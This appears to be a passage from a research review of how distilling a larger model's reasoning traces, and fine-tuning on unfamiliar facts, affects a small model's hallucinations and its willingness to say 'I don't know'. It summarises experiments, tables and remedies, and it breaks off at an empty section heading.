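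Studies disagree about whether rechecking makes a model's answers more accurate. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers when it rechecked them, and changed three right answers to wrong ones. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used phrases such as "check again" more often than other models did, and were more accurate when they used them. In the other models, responses with such phrases were less accurate than average.

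A student could also copy how often its teacher writes hedges such as "wait" or "maybe" without learning when it should itself be unsure. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model closely resembled DeepSeek-R1 in how often it used human-sounding words and logical connectors. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) takes the opposing view that phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" put a model's internal uncertainty into words that later reasoning steps can use.

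In the medical experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that the student model's hedges still carried information about which steps in an answer were reliable. But overall, the student hedged too rarely to reflect the large increase in its errors.

The length of traces offers weaker evidence that small models copy the form of a teacher's reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared how much models wrote on each problem with how long people took to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For its six students, it averaged 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied the teacher's long-windedness but did not learn when to think longer. However, the problems that are hard for people may not be those that are hard for a small model.

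### What selection by the final answer keeps

Many developers, including DeepSeek, discard traces whose final answer is wrong, but this does little to ensure that the steps in the remaining traces are true. On the 784 medical questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, its rate of false steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

The filter also removes every trace that ends in "I don't know," because that never matches a reference answer. If a teacher guesses among four equally likely names, the filter discards about three quarters of its guesses and keeps the ones that happen to be right, however confident they sound. The remaining examples seem to come from a teacher that always gives the right answer, and a student that imitated such a teacher perfectly would never abstain. The effect on the training examples follows from how the filter works, but the effect on students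 is an inference.

Jiang and colleagues used a related practice. When the teacher could not produce enough correct answers to a question, they showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that. These made up only 4.3% of the training examples but accounted for about a quarter of the increase in false steps. Retraining without them still raised the error rate on a sample of 500 questions from 31.0% to 46.1%.

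### Mostly mathematics and code

The strongest objection to the first link is that public collections of traces contain few rare facts. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used collections that consist almost entirely of mathematics and code. The second omits the correct-answer filter because none of the filters tested improved results enough to justify the lost examples. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists another collection, Open-R1, with 220,000 examples, all mathematics. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) reports that the makers of a compact reasoning model pooled several public collections and found no biology and only 0.835% chemistry.

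The objection does not hold for every collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, released a set in which more than a fifth of the examples are requests for information:

| Collection | Mathematics | Code | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114K | 78% | 18% | Science 4%, puzzles 1% |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 71% | 21% | Science 8% |
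| AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled (1.4 million) | 29% | 24% | Information seeking 22%, reasoning 10%, other 14% |

Zhao and colleagues' set contains about 310,000 requests for information, answered mostly by DeepSeek-R1. Across the whole set, 39.2% of examples had neither a reference answer nor a test case. The answers were screened partly with scores from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which could hardly recognise an error about an obscure fact. Zhao and colleagues warn users about deficiencies in the data's factual accuracy. Even OpenThoughts3 takes its science questions from a physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks, whose details a small model may well not know.

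A habit learned from mathematics might still spread to factual questions, since there is some evidence that habits cross subjects. Liu and colleagues trained a student on science examples chosen to contain many teacher sentences, and it scored 48.0% on a set of olympiad problems, mostly mathematics, against 44.0% for a student trained on randomly chosen examples. The medical student model's errors also spread to a different medical exam, where its accuracy stayed the same but its rate of false steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. However, the two sets of medical questions are much closer to each other than mathematics is to trivia.

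Schulman's argument gives little reason to expect mathematics traces to make a student assert facts it does not know, since a proof whose theorems the student already knows does not teach it to guess. The traces could still make the student abstain less, because nearly all of them end in an answer and so give it little practice at declining. This effect would not depend on the teacher knowing more than the student, so it should also appear in a model trained on its own correct solutions. Counting how often such a model and a distilled one abstain on SimpleQA, before and after training, would separate this explanation from Schulman's.

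## Experiments that fine-tune models on facts they do not know

The direct way to test Schulman's conjecture is to fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't know, vary the number of such facts, and see how its answers change. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The training text consisted of questions with short, correct answers from a public database rather than a teacher model's output, so the experiment tests whether training on unknown facts does harm, regardless of their source.

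### Four degrees of knowing

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection that turns entries in the database Wikidata into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers PaLM 2-S already knew, Gekhman and colleagues put each question to it with ten different prompts, each of which began with four random examples of similar questions and their answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

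| Category | Model's answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only in some random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
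| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A fact the model would produce once in a thousand attempts would probably still be labeled Unknown, but the label was mostly accurate. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on each category separately, none answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### Slow learning and late damage

Each training set had 6,142 examples, and the share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model for 50 epochs (passes over the data), by which time it answered every training question correctly. They also tested it on separate questions after each epoch and recorded when it scored highest, typically after five to ten epochs. Ending training at that point is called early stopping. The final test used facts that did not appear in training, so the model had to answer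 from what it had already stored.

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, by up to 14 points. Sets with more Unknown facts also had fewer known facts to learn from, which could itself have lowered accuracy, so Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. The deletion made almost no difference with early stopping, but it raised accuracy after 50 epochs, especially for sets that had contained a larger share of Unknown facts. Models fine-tuned without Unknown facts lost very little accuracy between their best epoch and the fiftieth.

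The damage came late because PaLM 2-S learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At its best epoch it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It did eventually learn the new facts, as readers who objected to Goldberg's essay had said a model would, but in doing so it lost some of the facts it already had.

To estimate that cost, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results after every epoch:

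test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of Known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. According to the formula, each Known example the model learns raises its accuracy on other questions, and each Unknown example lowers it by slightly more. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the fiftieth. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). U also rises with training time, so the formula alone can't prove that Unknown facts caused the fall, but the models trained without them show that longer training alone has little effect on accuracy.

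Fine-tuning on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues trained on twelve kinds, such as "Where is X located?", and tested on seven others, such as "Who founded X?" Accuracy on these seven fell by up to 6 points, and the coefficients in the matching formula were +3.2 and −3.0. This supports the third link in the argument against distillation, that the effect carries over to questions outside the training data. However, the new questions were similar to the training questions, since all of them asked for a single fact about a named person, place or work.

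### Which facts suffer

Overall accuracy hides much of the damage, because about a third of the test facts were Unknown from the start. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained separate models on each category alone, and one on the natural mix of all four. The table gives their accuracy at the best epoch and after 50 epochs:

| Training facts | All test facts, best epoch | All test facts, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown facts, best epoch | HighlyKnown facts, 50 epochs |
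|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model got only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown facts right, compared with 95.5% after training on the natural mix. More than a third of the natural mix was also Unknown, so a large minority of unknown facts did little harm to accuracy on well-known ones, even after 50 epochs. The harm was greater for less securely known facts. With the natural mix, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from 67.6% to 61.7%.

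A model can also lose facts without training on unknown ones. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same categories to Qwen2-7B and fine-tuned it only on MaybeKnown facts. Of the 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown, 21% dropped to a lower category. For LLaMA3-8B, the figure was 14%. Some facts change category by chance when the test is repeated, but after retesting the original model, Li and colleagues attributed a significant part of the change to fine-tuning.

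### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also took the training set that was half Unknown and replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". They report accuracy on the questions that the model answered, from which one can work out the results per 100 test questions:

| Training answers for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
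| Correct answer, best epoch | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", best epoch | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

After 50 epochs, the change had cut wrong answers by about two thirds and right answers by only about a ninth. PaLM 2-S therefore had some signal of what it did not know, as Schulman had supposed, and could learn to use it on new questions. The model trained on correct answers started with the same stored knowledge but never abstained.

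The remedy requires first testing what the model being fine-tuned knows, which a teacher's traces can't show. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refines the idea by weighting each example according to how well the model knows the fact. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and it expressed uncertainty more reliably on questions it could not answer.

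### Overconfidence that comes with learning

A model can become overconfident before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so the researchers knew exactly which people were in each model's training data. Their standard model had about 44 million parameters. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, an employer and a university.

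A model that knows nothing about a person can still learn how common each birthplace is. If there were 100 equally common cities, it should give each one a probability of 0.01, for an average loss of 4.6. If it instead gave one arbitrary city a probability of 0.9, its average loss would be about 6.8. Zucchet and colleagues used this kind of comparison to detect overconfidence about people who were not in the training data. This overconfidence appeared at the same time as the model began to learn facts about the people in the data, but the model was still less confident about people it had not seen than about people it had learned about.

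These models were overconfident without a teacher or fine-tuning on unknown facts, so a distilled student may already have been overconfident from its original training.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. In PaLM 2-S, by contrast, the damage had occurred as the model learned new facts. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage.

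### Unknown facts inside a chain of reasoning

A teacher's trace contains facts within longer text, along with conclusions based on them. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small-scale version of this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. Through further pre-training, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, and kept half of those 2,000 for testing. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

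The first experiment used plain questions. One model trained for three epochs on known facts of all four types. In each of four other versions, all the facts of one type, such as birth years, were unknown. Average accuracy on test questions of that type fell from 54% to 25%, although the model had learned every test fact beforehand. Accuracy fell only from 54% to 53% on the other three types, and from 20% to 16% on real facts from Wikidata.

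The damage depended heavily on whether the training set included any known facts of the same type. Replacing a small share of the birth years with unknown ones did little damage if the known ones stayed in the training set. When Dang and colleagues removed the known ones, the same few unknown facts did severe damage. A distillation set could contain a type of fact with only unknown examples, such as a few dozen questions about obscure prizes among thousands of algebra problems. The overall share of unknown facts would be tiny, so measuring it would not reveal the risk.

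In the reasoning tasks, the model had to recall a fact and then draw a conclusion from it. For example, when asked which field a person's major belongs to, it learned to write that the major was dentistry, that dentistry belongs to medicine, and that the answer was medicine. Dang and colleagues used twelve such tasks and made the facts behind one of them unknown at a time. Accuracy on that task fell from 70% to 39% on average, while accuracy on the Wikidata questions fell only from 28.6% to 27.9%. Unknown facts inside a chain of reasoning can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on the task that uses them, but in this experiment they barely changed accuracy on questions about unrelated facts.

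The harm spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. Accuracy dropped by 25.6% on the original questions. It dropped by 16.6% on questions that used nearly the same words to ask something different, such as whether a birth year is even when the original asked whether it is odd. It dropped by only 6.7% on questions that kept the meaning but changed most of the words. Traces vary much more in wording than these question templates do, which may limit the spread further.

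Dang and colleagues traced the harm to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. After training on unknown facts, the person's name had less influence on the answer. This resembles Schulman's account of a model that answers without looking up the fact. Training on known facts increased the name's influence, and moving a small batch of known examples to the end of training undid most of the harm. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable in their models, and they reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention. They attribute the harm to new facts corrupting memories in the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts.

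### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish a habit of answering from damage to stored facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed level and ended at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a somewhat smaller drop.

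Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might learn to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman proposed. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To compare them, they invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind beforehand and learned both completely. Training on a million new facts reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 points with the codes. If the cause were a lack of room for new facts, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

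They then tried two kinds of name intermediate between the codes and the realistic names, with 10,000 facts of each kind. The losses were 2.1 points for the codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for the realistic ones. The loss was larger the more closely the model's representations of the names resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning.

The explanation that Kaplan and colleagues offer treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. Suppose one training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, the step changes the score of answer y for Milan by

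η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The last factor is large when the names have similar representations, so the step also moves the model's answer for Milan towards "Greece". Training on a random code barely changes the answer for Milan, because the two have little in common. Many small changes can add up until the model prefers "Greece" to "Italy". This takes fewer steps for facts that the model held less firmly, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

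Their fix is to penalise the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. They train for one epoch on known facts, freeze a copy, and continue on the mixture with the loss

L = L_task + λ × D(copy, current model)

where D is the divergence between the two models' output probabilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this self-distillation, though no larger model takes part. The model still learned 93% of the Unknown facts, against 95% with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on held-out facts ended at 91% instead of 78%. If new facts are unnecessary, a developer can instead update only the attention layers. This kept held-out accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the Unknown facts.

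### Damaged knowledge and the habit of answering

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues use nearly the same definition and do not separate facts the model has forgotten from facts it still stores but fails to give. Both groups therefore measure damage to existing knowledge. The argument against distillation mainly concerns whether the student now answers questions that it never could have answered correctly.

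The experiment with invented places is good evidence that a general habit of answering does not cause the forgetting, because the codes should have taught the habit just as well as the realistic names. The model may still have learned to guess whenever it lacks an answer. It could do this and still place Milan in Italy, so a test on well-known facts would not detect the change. Tests of PaLM 2-S could not detect it either, because the model's training data did not include "I don't know", so it answered every question, even at its best epoch.

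Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, tested whether models still admit ignorance after being fine-tuned on new facts. They used instruction-trained versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, after checking that both could abstain on unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of new facts, two fictional and one from news published after the models' training data ended, and then asked unanswerable questions unrelated to those facts. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, both models learned the new facts perfectly but never acknowledged ignorance on the unanswerable questions, whichever set they had trained on. One question concerned the death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, which was that of Pope Francis. Before fine-tuning, Llama said it was not aware of any such announcement. Afterwards it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

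This result is much closer to what critics of distillation fear. But all the models in the comparison trained on new facts, so it can't show whether the novelty of the facts mattered. Every training question also came with an answer, and training on the same number of known facts might have removed just as many abstentions. Mixing in other data during training preserved between 49% and 81% of abstentions. Shen and colleagues' method, which updates only a small part of the model and keeps its responses to made-up names close to the original ones, preserved at least 95%. A model can therefore learn new facts without losing the ability to abstain, though ordinary fine-tuning did nothing to protect that ability.

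### How often a student sees each fact

DeepSeek's students made two to three passes over their traces, far fewer than the 50 epochs that damaged PaLM 2-S so much. If they learned unfamiliar facts as slowly as PaLM 2-S did, their training would have ended before most of the damage occurred. The training text also differs. An unfamiliar name accounts for nearly all of the loss when it is the whole answer, but only a small share in a trace of several thousand tokens, where the student has much else to learn.

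Kaplan and colleagues' most realistic test also suggests that a few passes over the training data do little harm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers came from a larger OpenAI model, so this was distillation, though without reasoning traces. Accuracy on well-known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over the first three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. The model ended up answering about six fewer of the 229 test questions correctly than it did at the start. Here too, they did not count abstentions.

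Other results suggest that limiting training to a few passes may not prevent the harm. In Dang and colleagues' experiment with plain questions, a single epoch cut accuracy on the affected type by about half, and 20 epochs did no more harm than one. Their model also learned faster than PaLM 2-S, and after three epochs it could answer about half of the unknown training questions. When they trained the model on unknown facts through further pre-training instead of fine-tuning, the harm grew with the number of updates to the weights. Unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known ones from 66% to 56% with the usual batch size, and from 42% to 2% with one example per update. DeepSeek's students trained on 800,000 examples, so they received many updates even in two passes, and they would have seen a fact that appeared in several traces more than two or three times.

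Developers also have a reason to make more passes over the same data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long reasoning traces and kept the total number of updates fixed. One pass over 51,200 traces gave an average score of 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, while 32 passes over 1,600 traces gave 39%. The gains levelled off once the model had memorised the traces. Its top prediction matched 79% of the training tokens after two passes, 84% after four and 100% after 32.

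Kopiczko and colleagues report no more forgetting than with a single pass over the larger set. But a model that predicts every token of its training traces has learned every unfamiliar name in them, at least in that context. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the damage came when the model had learned the unfamiliar facts in its training data.

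## Experiments on how models answer when they do not know

Most experiments on unknown facts, such as those by Kaplan and colleagues, measure which facts a model loses. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied how a fine-tuned model answers questions about things it never learned. They hypothesize that it defaults to the response that worked best, on average, for the training examples it could not answer. If that is right, a developer can replace confident guesses with "I don't know" by changing only those examples.

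### The best blind guess

When a training question is familiar, the model already associates it with the right answer, and fine-tuning has something to build on. An unfamiliar question offers no such association. The model can still reduce its loss by learning which responses are common among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

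P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. L is the loss, and s_i is the target answer for example i or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function. The result is the single set of probabilities over responses that gives the smallest total loss when used for every unfamiliar question.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model that does not know the answers to unfamiliar examples minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. Suppose they are multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and the answer is B for half of them and C for the other half. Giving B and C a probability of one half each results in an average loss of log 2, or 0.69, while spreading the probability evenly over all four options results in log 4, or 1.39.

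Gao's perfect imitator also averages over possible answers, but it uses whatever it can infer from the question. The blind guess is the extreme case in which the question provides no useful information. A real model asked for a prize winner will presumably still name a person rather than a city. In the preprint, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point to a similar effect in neural networks without pre-training, whose predictions drift towards a constant value as inputs become more unusual. That constant reflects all the training data, not just the unfamiliar part.

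### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and made two training sets. One had correct answers spread evenly over the four letters. The other had the same familiar questions, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

On new questions that were easy for the model, both versions favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first version moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the second moved towards a probability of one half each for B and C. The second version did this even when the right answer was A or D.

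The TriviaQA experiment is closer to the worry about distillation, since the model had to produce the answer itself. It used three sets of training answers:

| Answers in the training set | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | Abstains about as often as on familiar questions |

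The comparison between the last two sets matters most. Both had the same number of "I don't know" examples, so both showed the model how to abstain, but only one showed it when to do so. Goldberg had predicted this problem for students that copy a teacher's abstentions. A real teacher's examples would fall somewhere between the two sets, because the teacher mostly lacks obscure facts, which a small student is likely to lack too.

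Kang and colleagues use "unfamiliar" more loosely than Gekhman and colleagues use "unknown". A TriviaQA question was unfamiliar if more than 6 of the model's 12 sampled answers were wrong, so a question it got right five times still counted. An MMLU question was unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. The unfamiliar examples therefore included facts that the model partly knew, and the fallback still appeared. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best describes entirely unfamiliar questions and covers partly familiar ones less fully.

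The experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This probably makes it harder for the student model to memorise individual facts. A student that updates all its weights over several passes through the training data may learn more of the unfamiliar answers and guess blindly less often.

### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the best response when a model does not know the answer depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues started from a model that already abstained some of the time and trained it separately under two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 under one scheme and 0 under the other.

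If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Answering scores 5p − 3 points on average, where p is the chance of being right. If abstaining loses 3 points, answering is better whenever p is above zero, but if abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above 60%. A random guess among four letters has a 25% chance of being right and scores −1.75 on average, so it is better than abstaining only when abstaining loses the 3 points.

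On both MMLU and TriviaQA, the models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions under the first scheme and increasingly abstained under the second. They answered most familiar questions correctly under both schemes. Mistral 7B, a model from another company, showed the same patterns on TriviaQA, both under these schemes and with supervised fine-tuning.

Kang and colleagues also studied reward models, which learn to score responses when checking each one directly would be too slow. If the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were all correct responses, the model learned to rate unfamiliar responses as correct whether or not they were, and if those examples were all incorrect, it learned to rate unfamiliar responses as incorrect.

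This affected longer answers too. The researchers trained one reward model on scored biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, and a second on scored text from Llama 2 7B itself. The first greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar people and works. Reinforcement learning with the second led to fewer false statements and about as many true ones. For example, a model with only supervised fine-tuning described *Sam and Friends*, Jim Henson's puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog and its owner, Jimmy. After reinforcement learning with the second reward model, it said only that the show was a series of short films with puppets.

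### What a teacher supplies

These results suggest how distillation could cause false claims. A teacher that answers almost everything gives the student confident answers to learn from, even for questions the student knows nothing about. When the student doesn't know an answer, its best guess at how the teacher would respond is therefore a confident answer. If the teacher wrote "I don't know" for 2% of the training questions that the student could not answer, the student should abstain on only about 2% of such questions later.

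Applying these results to students trained on a larger model's reasoning is an inference, because Kang and colleagues never trained the answering model on a teacher's traces. Their targets in these experiments were a letter or a few words, whereas a trace may run to thousands of tokens and contain hedges and checks that the student also copies. They also tested each model on new questions of the same kind as its training questions, but a student trained on algebra has to answer questions about jazz bands.

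Their experiments changed the answers to unfamiliar questions but did not remove the questions for comparison. So they showed that a developer can control the fallback through these examples, but not that a model trained only on familiar facts would abstain.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, came closer to distillation by training a model on text from a version of itself that had access to documents. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and had both copies write biographies of 183 other people without documents. The model that wrote with documents had access to more facts than the copy trained on its text, but the two did not differ in size or reasoning ability.

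They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and reports the percentage that are supported:

| Model | Supported claims | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

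Of the two fine-tuned copies, the one trained on the better-informed writer's more accurate text was less accurate. It made almost the same number of true claims as the other copy, but about two more false claims per biography. The argument predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and Lin and colleagues do not report how much it would vary between training runs.

The gap was much larger with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When the preferred biography came from the writer with documents and the rejected one from the writer without, only 23.5% of the resulting model's claims had support, and it made 34.9 false claims per biography. When both biographies were written from memory and the preferred one had the higher FActScore, 41.6% of the model's claims had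 support. The second method also selected directly for accuracy, so the gap does not measure the effect of unfamiliar facts alone.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on general instructions. After training on answers written by people, 44.7% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 48.5% after training on answers it had written itself. Training on its own answers also gave a better score on a second test, by 3.4 points, but a worse score on a third, by 1.1 points. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 53.1% on biographies when given a few examples, so even training on its own answers lowered accuracy, and unfamiliar facts can't explain that drop.

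*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extended the comparison to three chat models with about 7 billion parameters, and to plot summaries and medical terms as well as biographies. All the training texts for a given topic contained the same number of claims. The figures below give the percentage of supported claims in the biographies:

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
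| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own text, claims the model appears to believe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

For the last row, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether each claim was true. Training shortened Mistral's biographies from 63 claims to about 10, which accounts for part of the improvement over no training. But length does not explain the differences between the training texts, which were equally long.

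Without filtering for truth, a model's own text gave better results than Wikipedia in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. The clearest evidence that unfamiliarity does harm comes from applying the classifier to the Wikipedia text. Dropping true claims that Mistral did not seem to believe raised its accuracy score on biographies from 54.9% to 66.9%, and on plot summaries from 34.4% to 64.8%.

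*Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) got a different result with a real teacher. Training Llama 3 on answers from the more capable GPT-4o reduced hallucination about as much as training it on its own answers. But the student was answering questions about products from retrieved documents, so it had been given the relevant facts. Goldberg's version of the argument predicts little harm in that case.

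### The same test on newer models

The nearest repeat of Kang and colleagues' reward experiment is by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a different group from the one that built SimpleQA. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already tuned to follow instructions, on questions from one collection and tested them on that collection and three others. The table shows Llama's average results without documents, per 100 questions:

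| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, correct answer to every question | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Supervised, "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Both reward schemes gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As in the earlier study, the model stopped abstaining when abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer. Qwen did the same. Smaller changes in the reward for abstaining also affected how often models abstained. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%. In a version of the test with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions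 at these three rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers made the model stop abstaining, including on datasets it had not trained on. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts in sequence, the original model answered 64.7% of questions wrong and declined to answer 24.8%, while the fine-tuned model answered 90.9% wrong and declined none. This supports the second and third links in the argument against distillation, at least for short answers to factual questions.

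But unfamiliar facts in the training text can't be the only reason the model stopped abstaining. It also stopped under reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for abstaining, which rewarded correct answers the model had produced itself. Neither method gave the model any reason to decline a question it could not answer. A distilled student could stop abstaining in the same way even if its teacher knew no more than it did.

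*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that had rarely abstained, one point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model could have earned full marks by always abstaining, but it still answered many questions. On a test about lesser-known facts, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The paper's explanation is that keeping its confident right answers and abstaining elsewhere required the smallest change in behaviour.

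In other cases, training makes a model abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that this can happen with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The training method compares several responses to the same question. If these include only wrong answers and abstentions, it always favours abstaining. Once every response is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and learning stops. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers with a simple rule, the trained model answered only 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly, and declined the rest.

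### How far the habit spreads

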